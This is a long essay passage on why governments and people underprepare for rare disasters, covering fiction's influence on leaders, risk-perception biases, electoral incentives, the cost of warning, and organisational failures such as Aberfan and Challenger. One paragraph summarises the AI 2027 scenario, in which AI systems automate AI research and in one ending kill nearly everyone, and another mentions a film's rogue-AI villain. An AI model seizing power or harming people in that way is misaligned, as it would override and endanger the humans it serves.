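The best argument for disaster fiction is that it sometimes reaches people whom reports do not. Five cases are often cited, and some are much better documented than others.

**Ronald Reagan and *WarGames*.** In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan watched it at Camp David in June 1983 and a few days later asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. This is the clearest case of a film affecting policy, although Kaplan wrote about these events more than thirty years later. Specialists had been warning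 about the problem since the 1960s, and one of them, Willis Ware, had advised the film's writers.

Ronald Reagan saw *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, before ABC broadcast it in November 1983, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". The diary is excellent evidence of how he felt, but it does little to support the popular claim that the film led to the 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. Reagan already hated nuclear weapons, and the treaty came four years later, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power.

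Richard Preston's 1997 novel *The Cobra Event* describes an attack on New York with an engineered virus. The *New York Times* reported in 1998 that the book had alarmed President Bill Clinton and that he had asked officials how plausible it was. That spring he met outside scientists and sought more money for defence against biological weapons, and in 1999 the United States set up a national stockpile of drugs and vaccines. This is the most encouraging case for preparedness, because the money bought supplies before an attack. But Clinton had other reasons to worry. A Japanese cult had released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Iraq had admitted the same year that it had produced biological weapons.

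Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary, said in a radio interview in February 2021 that the film *Contagion* had taught him to expect a fierce row over who would be vaccinated first, and that this was one reason he had pushed to order enough doses for everyone. He added that the film was not his primary source of advice. The only evidence of its influence is his own account, given after the vaccine programme had become a success. Other rich countries ordered plenty of doses without crediting the film. Hancock had been health secretary since 2018, but the film seems to have affected what he bought during the pandemic, not what Britain had in stock when it began.

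**Joe Biden and *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*.** The villain of this 2023 film is a rogue AI. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched it at Camp David and, if he wasn't already concerned, had found plenty more to worry about. Biden signed an executive order on AI that October. Reed's story is closer to an anecdote than to evidence of influence, because Biden's staff had been working on AI policy before the film came out, and Reed, who was promoting the order, described the film as reinforcing a worry.

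A more recent example is a written scenario, *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI systems automate AI research and, in one of its two endings, kill nearly everyone. The following month, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat raised the idea of pausing AI development, Vance wondered whether China would pause as well. Nothing in the interview suggests that the scenario changed his policy.

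People retell all of these stories because they are good stories. Some ministers must have watched *Contagion* in 2011 and done nothing, but nobody keeps a list of them. A fair estimate of fiction's influence would have to count them too.

Where fiction helped, it prompted a powerful person to ask a question that specialists could already answer. *WarGames* was useful because Reagan could ask a general whose people understood computer security. But the film gave no guidance on which agency should protect civilian computers. Reagan's directive gave the National Security Agency a large role, which Congress reduced in 1987. Similarly, a minister could learn from *Contagion* to order plenty of vaccine, but not to prepare for mass testing.

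## The view that people misjudge rare risks

Most people who decide whether to prepare for a rare disaster have never been through one, although a film like *Contagion* can give a minister a vivid idea of a pandemic. They therefore judge the risk with habits of mind they formed on everyday problems. Many psychologists and behavioural economists think these habits fail in predictable ways, and that this explains much of the failure to prepare.

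### Six biases

The best-known version of this view is *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), by Meyer and Kunreuther of the Wharton School. They trace most errors in disaster preparedness to six biases and propose remedies for each.

**Myopia** means judging costs and benefits over too short a period. As Hurricane Sandy approached the US east coast in 2012, almost 60% of residents in threatened areas said they would evacuate, but fewer than 40% said so once the orders came (Milch, Broad and colleagues, 2018, *Decision Science Perspectives on Hurricane Vulnerability*). Leaving had seemed sensible until it meant packing and finding somewhere to sleep. Some willing people may have left before the interviewers rang, though the interviewers noticed no drop in the number at home. For homeowners who balk at the cost of flood-proofing, Meyer and Kunreuther suggest a long-term loan paired with lower insurance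 premiums. If the work is worth doing, the yearly saving on premiums should exceed the loan repayments.

**Amnesia** is forgetting the lessons of past disasters too quickly. Meyer told Knowledge at Wharton about a cash machine he found in a field in Pass Christian, Mississippi. It was all that Hurricane Katrina had left of a shopping centre. The centre had been built where a hurricane destroyed a condominium complex in 1969. The landowner knew this history, but so many years had passed without a storm that the risk seemed small, and he hoped somebody would build condominiums there again. Meyer thinks people remember the event but forget how it felt. The remedy is flood insurance that renews automatically for several years, because households tend to drop their cover after a few years without a flood.

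**Optimism** is underestimating the chance of harm, especially to oneself. The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* uses it to help explain why some people ignored official warnings before Katrina and Sandy. Meyer and Kunreuther suggest stating the risk over a longer period. A 1% yearly chance sounds negligible, but over 25 years it adds up to 22% (1 − 0.99²⁵). In their own summary, they give the 25-year figure as "greater than 1-in-4", but the risk would take 29 years to reach that level. Kunreuther gives the correct figure, more than 1 in 5, in Penn Today's *Why don't we better prepare for disasters?* The US Federal Emergency Management Agency now asks people to think about floods over 30 years, but Meyer and Kunreuther say only that such reframing "may help".

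**Inertia** is a preference for the status quo when the benefits of changing are uncertain. Hurricane Ike flooded thousands of homes around Galveston, Texas, in 2008, and only 39% of the owners had flood insurance, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *6 Reasons We Aren't Prepared for Disasters*. Meyer and Kunreuther suggest including flood cover in ordinary home insurance and letting people opt out for a refund. Meyer suggests that cities could similarly set aside money for protective works every year unless somebody argues for removing it.

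**Simplification** means considering only a few of the relevant facts. Milch and colleagues surveyed coastal residents before Hurricane Earl in 2010 and found that 79% were most worried about wind and only 6% about flooding, although flooding was the main danger. People also tend to take one precaution and feel that they have dealt with the problem. In Meyer's figures for Hurricane Sandy, 75% of residents had stocked up on supplies but only 21% had an evacuation plan. He would give people the most important step first, then the next, instead of the usual checklist, which can run to 60 items.

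**Herding** is copying what other people do, usually by not buying insurance because the neighbours haven't. But in 2005, a few weeks after Katrina, residents of Houston fled Hurricane Rita at almost the same time, many unsure whether they needed to go. Meyer told Knowledge at Wharton that more than 100 people died in the evacuation, more than the storm itself killed. The proposed remedy is a seal of approval for houses that meet safety standards, to encourage neighbours to meet them too.

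Meyer and Kunreuther don't expect to cure any of these biases. In their "behavioural risk audit", planners pick a hazard, work out how each bias would appear and what preparation it would prevent, and then choose and rank the remedies. This seems a sensible way to design an insurance policy. The list is weaker as an explanation of past failures, because nearly any failure fits at least one of the biases. In Meyer and Kunreuther's table, people's reluctance to buy or keep flood insurance appears under four of the six. We therefore can't tell from the 39% figure from Galveston which bias was at work, or whether people couldn't afford the premiums.

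### Reading the odds and living with them

According to prospect theory, the standard psychological account of choices under risk, people who are told a small probability act as if it were larger than it is. This tendency alone would lead people to buy too much flood insurance, so it doesn't explain why they are optimistic about rare disasters.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues suggested an answer in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They gave 100 students in Haifa, Israel, choices between gambles for small sums of money. Half read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, one for each gamble, and could press each as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real. Each press produced a random outcome at the true odds. There were six choices, and 25 students from each group faced each one. The table shows three of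 the choices.

| Option | Chosen by students who read the odds | Chosen by students who sampled |
|---|---|---|
| A sure loss of 3 points, over a 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| A 10% chance of winning 32 points, over a sure gain of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| An 80% chance of winning 4 points, over a sure gain of 3 | 36% | 88% |

The first choice is much like buying insurance. The sure loss of 3 points was slightly smaller than the gamble's average loss of 3.2. Most students who knew the odds took the sure loss, while most of those who had sampled took the gamble. In the third choice, the rare event is the 20% chance of winning nothing, and it again deterred more of the students who had read the odds than of those who had sampled. Across all six choices, the share of students picking a given option differed between the two groups by an average of 36 percentage points.

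One reason is that the students typically pressed the buttons only about 15 times in all, so many of them rarely or never saw the rare outcome. In the insurance-like choice, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its true odds implied went on to gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Recent presses also seemed to influence their choices more, since the second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of the final choices and the first half 59%.

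Psychologists disagree about how much of this is a bias. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that the students had merely drawn unrepresentative samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even beyond this sampling error. If Fox and Hadar are right, a family that has never had a flood is drawing a reasonable conclusion from thin evidence, and a good flood map should fix the problem. I expect the map to help less than that, because people seem to quickly favor their own experience over a stated probability. In experiments where people choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they prefer the sure loss at first but switch to the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds.

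With a 1% yearly risk of flooding, about 82% of homeowners will see no flood in 20 years (0.99²⁰), so most of them will have only reassuring experience. Neighbours tend to experience the same floods, so asking around the town adds little evidence. Pandemics affect the whole world at once, so asking people in other countries adds little either. At the rate Marani and colleagues estimated, once in 59 years, an official has a 71% chance of completing a 20-year career without an epidemic as intense as COVID-19.

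### Lucky escapes

The decision researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have found that near misses can make people worse at judging rare risks, even though near misses are more common than disasters and show what could have happened.

In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), participants responded to a hypothetical hurricane threat. Those who learned that an earlier storm had narrowly missed and done no harm were less likely to take protective measures than those who had heard nothing about earlier storms. Hearing about a near miss with obvious signs of damage did not have this effect. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic but did not change their general willingness to take risks.

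In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" if it reassures people and "vulnerable" if it alarms them. If trees happen to stop a mudslide just short of a house, the owner can conclude that the house is safe there or that it was nearly buried. Dillon thinks these interpretations affect how dangerous the event feels but hardly change people's estimates of its likelihood. If so, repeating the odds will do little, and officials would do better to describe the harm that almost happened.

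The evidence from real storms is mixed. Meyer says that people who have been through a weak hurricane are the most at risk of not preparing, and that newcomers to a coast often prepare better. But Dillon also describes a study of South Carolina residents who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996. The storm struck North Carolina instead, and the false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran threatened soon afterwards.

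A more recent survey covered Hurricane Dorian, which threatened Florida in 2019 but missed. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024) interviewed 871 residents during the threat and 255 of them again some months later, when they were less worried about flooding. This is weak evidence of false reassurance, since anyone would worry less once the hurricane had gone. It would be more useful to measure what the same people did before the next storm.

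### Thousands of times as many deaths

People can also misjudge a disaster's size. Concern tends to grow much more slowly than the number of deaths, a pattern psychologists call scope insensitivity or neglect of scale. The usual explanation is that concern depends on feeling, and that nobody can feel a thousand times as sad about a thousand deaths as about one.

Human extinction is the extreme case. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely extinction was and how likely it would have to be for preventing it to be society's top priority. The median American put the chance at 5% within a century and said it would have to be 30% to be the top priority. In China, the medians were 15% and 40%. These respondents did not treat extinction as practically impossible, and the American estimate was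 close to the 6% median in a survey of specialists. When another group of Americans ranked eight social problems, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

In a third study, with 1,000 Americans, the researchers first asked half the participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the loss of the city. Judging by expected deaths, even someone who would put saving the city first only if its destruction were certain should make preventing extinction the top priority at a chance of 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125%. The median answer of 9.5% was 760 times that.

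The lower threshold also did not change how participants ranked extinction against healthcare and other current problems. In a separate experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probability by harm did not change priorities either, but it reduced the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

I think these results are strong evidence that people neglect scale, but not that they oppose preparing. Many people handle small percentages badly, and some may reasonably think that present suffering should come first. The median American said that 11% of the world's income should go towards preventing extinction, and thought that 2% was being spent. People can easily be generous in a survey, but judging by these answers, public opinion is not what keeps spending low.

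In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked British participants to compare no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Among those who ranked the three in that order, from best to worst, only 23% thought the difference between the second and third was larger than the difference between the first and second. The majority's answer is what counting deaths would give, since going from no catastrophe to 80% adds four times as many deaths as going from 80% to everyone, though it is sometimes taken for neglect of scale. But it leaves out future generations. The share rose to 50% when participants were reminded that survivors could recover and humanity could go on for a long time, and to 77% when they were told to expect a very long and happy future. Whether leaving out future generations is a mistake is partly a moral question,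 so experiments alone can't settle it.

### Too much fear

Surveys taken as Hurricanes Isaac and Sandy approached contradict the simplest form of the view, that people treat a small chance as no chance. In *The Dynamics of Hurricane Risk Perception*, Meyer, Baker and colleagues (2014) found that residents overestimated the chance of hurricane-force winds reaching their homes but underestimated the damage such winds could do. Meyer describes people who put the chance at 80% or 90% but had bought only a couple of extra bottles of water.

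Some rare risks get too much attention. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when an outcome is frightening enough, people think about how bad it would be and barely consider how likely it is. An experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) showed this pattern. Participants would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the risk was losing $20, they would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance.

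The standard example involving governments is counterterrorism spending. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), John Mueller and Mark Stewart estimated that the United States spent more than $1 trillion extra on domestic security in the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They concluded that the benefits fell far short of the cost. Probability neglect is one possible reason for the spending. But some of it may have deterred attacks, and politicians had good reason to fear being blamed for another one.

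Neglect and overreaction could have the same cause. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, only one of the 19 students who rarely or never saw the 32-point prize gambled on it, but four of the six who saw it at least as often as expected did. People seem to give a rare event too little weight until they see it, and then perhaps too much. That would fit the behavior of the airline industry, which resisted reinforced cockpit doors for years and then installed them within weeks of the September 11 attacks. This theory is also better than a list of six biases because evidence could disprove it. For example, a country that kept its pandemic stockpile full through decades without a pandemic would count against it.

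### From households to governments

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students, homeowners and people answering online surveys. Governments employ analysts to calculate probabilities, and a minister who reads their reports is like the students who read the odds. If the laboratory results applied directly to governments, they would give rare disasters too much weight.

Expertise does not seem to fully protect people from misjudging rare risks. According to Newswise, near misses also reassured professional risk experts. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer after them. A health minister who has read about a 1% risk and then seen several years pass without a disaster may also come to trust that experience more than the estimate. Kunreuther and Meyer (2020) accept in *Role of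 Heuristics and Biases in Decision-making for Low Probability Events* that decision-makers in government and business have biases too.

But Meyer also says that companies, especially utilities, are often fairly good at planning for risk, and that he and Kunreuther aimed their book more at organisations without that expertise. This makes it harder to blame the six biases for the failures of a national health department. Kunreuther has a different explanation for politicians, "Not in My Term of Office", which he abbreviates as NIMTOFF. A politician who thinks this way may understand the risk but expect it to fall on a successor. Restating a 1% yearly chance as 22% over 25 years would probably not change that politician's mind, because few politicians expect to be in office that long.

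## The view that politicians gain little from preparing

A politician who thinks "Not in My Term of Office" may have judged the risk correctly. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost the country $100 billion. The government could spend $10 billion on equipment that would last 20 years and halve the damage. The equipment would save an average of $1 billion a year (2% of $50 billion), or $20 billion over its life, which is twice its price. But a leader who serves four years has only about an 8% chance of facing the disaster (1 − 0.98⁴). The equipment would save an average of $4 billion in that time, and the leader would have to fund the whole $10 billion. The other $16 billion in savings would go to the leader's successors, who may belong to another party.

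On this view, underpreparation is a rational response to incentives, so better information about probabilities would not fix it. But leaders would have an incentive to prepare if voters rewarded them at the next election for buying the equipment, whether or not the disaster came. Political scientists disagree about whether voters do this.

### Votes for relief

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in almost every US county. They sorted federal programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They added up what each county received in the three years before an election. Their model allowed for lasting differences between counties, national swings, disaster damage and the county's previous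 vote. In effect, they tested whether the president's party did better than usual in a county that had received more money than usual.

It did better when the money was for relief. An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, even for projects that began and ended within one presidential term.

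Healy and Malhotra also estimated that an extra dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $7.37 of damage within four years, and about $15 when later years were counted, with allowances for interest and wear. Where preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1% higher, damage in the next cycle was about 0.1% lower. The estimated return was large because damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, while preparedness spending over the previous two cycles averaged $670 million.

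The $15 figure is a rough estimate. The standard error in their regression is consistent with a four-year saving of about $1.60 to $13 for each dollar spent, and even the low end is more than the spending itself. The $15 is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list would probably return less.

Federal spending on preparedness fell relative to relief, as the votes would predict. Before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election, it spent 5 cents, or 1 cent excluding fire department grants that were mostly a response to terrorism. Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party got more relief for the same damage, but not significantly more preparedness money.

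Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but not in the usual sense, because spending just before an election earned no more votes than spending a year or two earlier. Relief spending won votes only when it went directly to individuals, while relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness spending did. Voters may therefore have been rewarding direct payments rather than favouring relief over preparedness. There is too little data to test this, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals.

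Malhotra later argued in Good Authority, a political science publication, that these incentives plausibly explain much of why the United States was so poorly equipped for a pandemic. He was extrapolating, since the preparedness programmes in the 2009 data dealt mainly with floods, fires, storms and earthquakes.

French voters seem similar. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. A disaster reduced a mayor's chances, and voters did not reward prevention plans, although the plans could reduce the harm to a town's budget. In American cities, Taheri Hosseinkhani (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters*, found that a disaster in the same quarter as the election raised the mayor's vote share by more than six percentage points, while an earlier one had no effect. French mayors therefore have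 some reason to prevent disasters, though a weak one if the risk is 2% a year. If the American result is right, a mayor can even gain votes from a disaster that prevention would have stopped.

### What voters say they want

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short argue that researchers have wrongly taken the lack of electoral reward for prevention as evidence that the public doesn't support it. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and asked whether the government should give priority to prevention or relief. 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Even among Republicans and people who distrust the government, majorities chose prevention. Before the survey mentioned prevention, 30% of respondents brought it up in their own words, about as many as brought up relief.

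The researchers also described four governors running for re-election. One had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention, and another had done the same to spend more on relief. The third had refused to increase spending on prevention, and the fourth had refused to increase spending on relief. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief.

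The survey's wording probably raised support for prevention. It described prevention as spending "ahead to prevent a future disaster", which implies that the spending works, but real voters can't be sure it will. Respondents also had nothing at stake. To check how people actually vote, Gilens and colleagues looked for every state ballot measure from 1990 to 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Legislatures had put 11 of these on general election ballots, and voters passed nine (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums. One more defeat would have reversed that comparison, but the result suggests that voters will often agree to pay. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. In Los Angeles County, which most of the projects would not directly protect, 67% voted for it.

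These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's. Every survey respondent learned what the governor had done, but few voters in a real election know what the president spent on flood maps. They are more likely to notice relief, which arrives as a cheque soon after a widely reported disaster. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino that also attributed opposition to preparedness to missing or mistaken information rather than a lack of personal experience of disasters.

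If the problem is that voters don't know about preparations, politicians could advertise them. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. According to Healy and Malhotra, the change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000, when they held the presidency, was 1.9% higher in participating counties than elsewhere. They consider this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme had reportedly helped to limit the earthquake's damage.

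Politicians may also misread voters. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, and found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on the same study, reports that legislators respond to what they think voters want but are still more willing to pay for relief. Correcting their beliefs about voters would therefore probably narrow the gap between their support for relief and for preparedness, but not close it.

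Short's experiment shows that people say they would reward prevention if they knew about it, but a leader still has to make sure they hear about it. He therefore goes too far in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) when he says "you are wrong" to officials who assume that voters will not reward prevention.

Some theorists think that even well-informed voters could fail to reward prevention. A leader who wants billions for a disaster that may never happen might be prudent or might be steering contracts to friends, and voters can't tell which. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a model in which only politicians know their own motives. Fully rational voters re-elect incumbents at very high rates, even though they are certain that the incumbents spend too little on prevention. The model shows that underspending can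 happen even when voters are rational, but it doesn't show that distrust is the cause in practice. Gilens and colleagues' respondents thought the risk of corruption was a fairly weak reason to prefer relief to prevention.

### Protection that everybody shares

Most preparedness is a public good, meaning that it protects people whether or not they pay for it, and protecting one person doesn't reduce the protection available to others. A levee protects every house behind it, including those whose owners opposed building it. Each resident would like the others to pay, so governments usually have to fund levees with taxes.

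Governments face the same problem with each other, and no world government can tax them. Suppose a disease laboratory costs a country $50 million and prevents $200 million in losses worldwide on average, $20 million of them at home. The world gains four times the cost, but the country that pays loses $30 million. A country with excellent laboratories is also still exposed to outbreaks that start in countries with poor ones. It could pay for laboratories abroad, but its voters are even less likely to notice those than laboratories at home.

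Unlike disease surveillance, a stock of masks mainly protects the country that owns it, and each mask a nurse uses leaves one fewer for everybody else. Countries' reliance on one another therefore explains weak disease surveillance better than it explains empty national stockpiles.

A tragedy of the commons occurs when each user of a shared resource gains by taking too much of it, as with overfishing. Societies can learn from experience to cooperate on such problems. A fishing village, for example, can see its catch shrink and agree on limits. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) describes a different problem, in which people misperceive and mismanage rare catastrophic risks. Nobody can learn by trial and error from a catastrophe that happens once, and Wiener considers this a better argument for acting in advance than uncertainty. He also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe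 can make another more likely. Research on dangerous viruses, for example, could help to produce a vaccine, but it could also cause an outbreak through a laboratory accident.

Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about risks of this kind, whereas the public worries more than experts about dangers people have experienced. Coleman and colleagues' surveys on human extinction only partly fit this, because Americans gave extinction a low priority but thought it about as likely as specialists did.

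Rare global risks also lack an organised constituency. Flood victims can call their representatives, but the people a better pandemic plan would save do not know that it would save them, and some have not been born. Gilens and colleagues suggest that officials may respond more to small, vocal groups than to a large majority that favours prevention but does not press for it.

### The cost of giving a warning

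An expert who warns of an unlikely disaster has incentives much like the politician's. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten experiments on these incentives, with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risk who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous virus emerging within three years. Without a vaccine, the virus would kill millions. The participants could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm, but the money would be wasted if the virus never emerged.

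The researchers told half the participants that their names would be public and the other half that they would stay anonymous. They assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Named in public | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of warning | 4.56 | 5.25 |
| Concern about blame | 4.12 | 2.90 |

In another experiment, some participants imagined a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people. Others imagined one with a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected deaths were almost equal. Participants were more willing to give up a quarter of their monthly income to warn anonymously when the storm was unlikely. In a group of 498 elected local officials in the United States, participants also preferred anonymity more strongly for an unlikely, large loss of revenue than for a likely, small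 one. AI researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than for warning of a likely, milder one.

The warnings were imaginary, and the effects were modest. Even participants whose names would be public were, on average, slightly more likely than not to warn. Experts warned of a pandemic many times before 2020, so silence among experts can't explain much of the failure to prepare for it. Participants were more willing to warn when others had already done so or when there was objective evidence of the danger, so fear of blame probably matters more for speculative risks that nobody has raised yet.

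The fear is reasonable, because a correct warning about a 5% risk will usually look wrong afterwards. In 19 cases out of 20, the virus does not emerge and the public sees only the $10 billion bill. But if the virus would kill two million people, a 5% chance of it means 100,000 expected deaths. The vaccine would then cost $100,000 per death prevented, on average, a small fraction of the $7 million per life that Cutler and Summers used for COVID-19. People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, which psychologists call outcome bias. Caviola and colleagues found this bias even among judges and lawyers, who thought a warning less justified when the danger had not materialised.

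An expert's track record is often too short to show whether their warnings are sound. If an expert gives 20 warnings about unrelated dangers and each has a 5% chance of coming true, there is a 36% chance that none of them does (0.95²⁰). A careless alarmist could have the same record. The essay *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* proposes scoring all the predictions a person or movement has made, instead of mocking each one that fails. This is a good idea for people who make hundreds of forecasts, but an expert on pandemics may give only a few serious warnings in a career. It is easier for experts to state the odds when they give a warning. Study participants blamed a mistaken warner less when the warner had said how likely the danger was.

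### Armies, aircraft and asteroids

Governments do prepare for some rare disasters, which a theory based only on short terms of office could not explain. A major war may be no more likely in a given four years than a severe pandemic, but countries maintain armies through decades of peace. As Gilens and colleagues point out, defence and disaster prevention have a lot in common. Both address uncertain threats, protect whole communities, invite corruption and are popular with the public.

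One difference is that people benefit from defence spending every year. Soldiers draw salaries, contractors win orders and towns depend on their bases, so a politician who cuts the budget faces organised opposition even when no war seems likely. Governments also use their armed forces between major wars, whereas a pandemic stockpile may sit in a warehouse until it expires.

In aviation, crashes and near misses are frequent enough for investigators to learn from them. Airlines lose customers when passengers feel unsafe, and they can pass on much of the cost of safety through ticket prices. But airlines were also the organised group that blocked reinforced cockpit doors before the September 2001 attacks. An organised group helps preparedness only when its members gain from the particular measure.

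Asteroid detection is the hardest case for the incentives view to explain, since it has no large industry behind it and a major impact is far less likely than a pandemic. In 1998 Congress asked NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and NASA eventually did. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. The low cost probably helps explain why the government acted, as the 2022 mission cost about $325 million, or roughly a dollar per American. No powerful group had to give anything up, and astronomers and NASA also wanted the work for its scientific value. Other astronomers can check an asteroid's orbit, so a warning doesn't depend on one expert's judgement. Even so, NASA missed Congress's 2020 deadline for finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide.

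The incentives view is therefore stronger as a claim about who gains, who pays and what voters can see than as a claim about the length of a term. But visible measures are not always useful. Healy and Malhotra contrast neglected flood defences with airport security, which passengers see on every trip and which may get too much money. A leader who wants credit before a disaster has reason to choose preparations that look impressive, and may leave office before anyone finds out whether they work.

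## The view that organisations plan for the wrong disaster

People who sincerely want to prevent a disaster can also make preparations that look impressive and don't work. Sociologists who study accidents often find that somebody in or near the organisation knew about the danger beforehand, while the organisation was preparing for something else. Those who knew may have had no power to act, or may have told managers who had come to see the danger as normal. If this is right, longer terms of office and a better grasp of probability would not be enough, because the person in charge may never receive the warning in a form that seems to require action.

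### How danger signs get lost

The British sociologist Barry Turner built his theory from public inquiries into three disasters. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) divides a disaster into six stages, and he expanded the theory in a book two years later. One of his cases, the collapse of a heap of colliery waste above the Welsh village of Aberfan, illustrates the stages.

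1. Starting point: people share beliefs about what is dangerous and follow rules based on them. British mining engineers worried about dangers underground, and the National Coal Board had no policy on waste heaps.
2. Incubation: events that contradict those beliefs pile up, but people overlook or misread them. The Board tipped waste over a spring at Aberfan, and earlier slides there did not change its practice.
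3. Precipitating event: something happens that nobody can explain away. On 21 October 1966, the heap began to move.
4. Onset: the waste buried a school and nearby houses, killing 144 people, 116 of them children.
5. Rescue and salvage: miners and villagers dug for survivors.
6. Readjustment: an inquiry worked out what had happened, and Parliament passed a law on waste heaps in 1969.

Incubation matters most, because it can last for years and is the only stage when anyone could prevent the disaster. Turner found that organisations held rigid beliefs, neglected complaints from outsiders and were distracted from the main problem by lesser ones, which he called "decoys". At Aberfan, a council engineer complained in 1963 about wet slurry above the school. The Board eventually stopped tipping slurry, which seemed to settle the matter, but it kept adding ordinary waste to the heap.

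Mike Lauder, who has applied Turner's theory to later failures, points out that people must recognise something as abnormal before they can treat it as a warning, and that the line between normal and abnormal is hard to draw. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how that line can move in her ten-year study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was never supposed to reach them, but in 1981 engineers found that it had damaged one. They investigated, tried fixes and concluded that the seal could tolerate some damage. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning safely. Engineers then compared new damage with the damage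 they had already accepted, rather than with the original design.

Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, calls this process the "normalisation of deviance". She rejects the usual account of Challenger, in which managers under pressure to launch knowingly overrode the engineers. The engineers did object to launching in the cold, but they lacked the data to persuade managers who had seen the joints survive many times. She also blames the way knowledge was scattered among separate groups. In a later preface, she discusses the similar decisions that led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Her theory explains how conscientious people can drift into danger, but it is difficult to apply in advance. Engineers have to accept some anomalies or nothing would fly, and an anomaly they have properly tested can look much like one they have merely got used to.

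In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (1999) examines plans for recovering from nuclear war, evacuating the area around a nuclear plant and cleaning up huge oil spills. Planners had almost no experience of doing any of this, so they reasoned from smaller or more familiar emergencies. Clarke calls the results "fantasy documents". In his view, the plans had no chance of working, but they reassured the public and the organisations by making the danger look controllable.

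His oil example is Prince William Sound in Alaska, where the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons. The industry had promised in its plan to have equipment at the scene within about five hours. The equipment took more than twice as long to arrive, partly because the response barge was out of service. A faster response would have made a limited difference, since crews rarely recover more than a small share of a large spill at sea. But it was hard for a company to ship oil without a plan, and regulators could not easily approve a plan stating how little oil crews were likely to recover.

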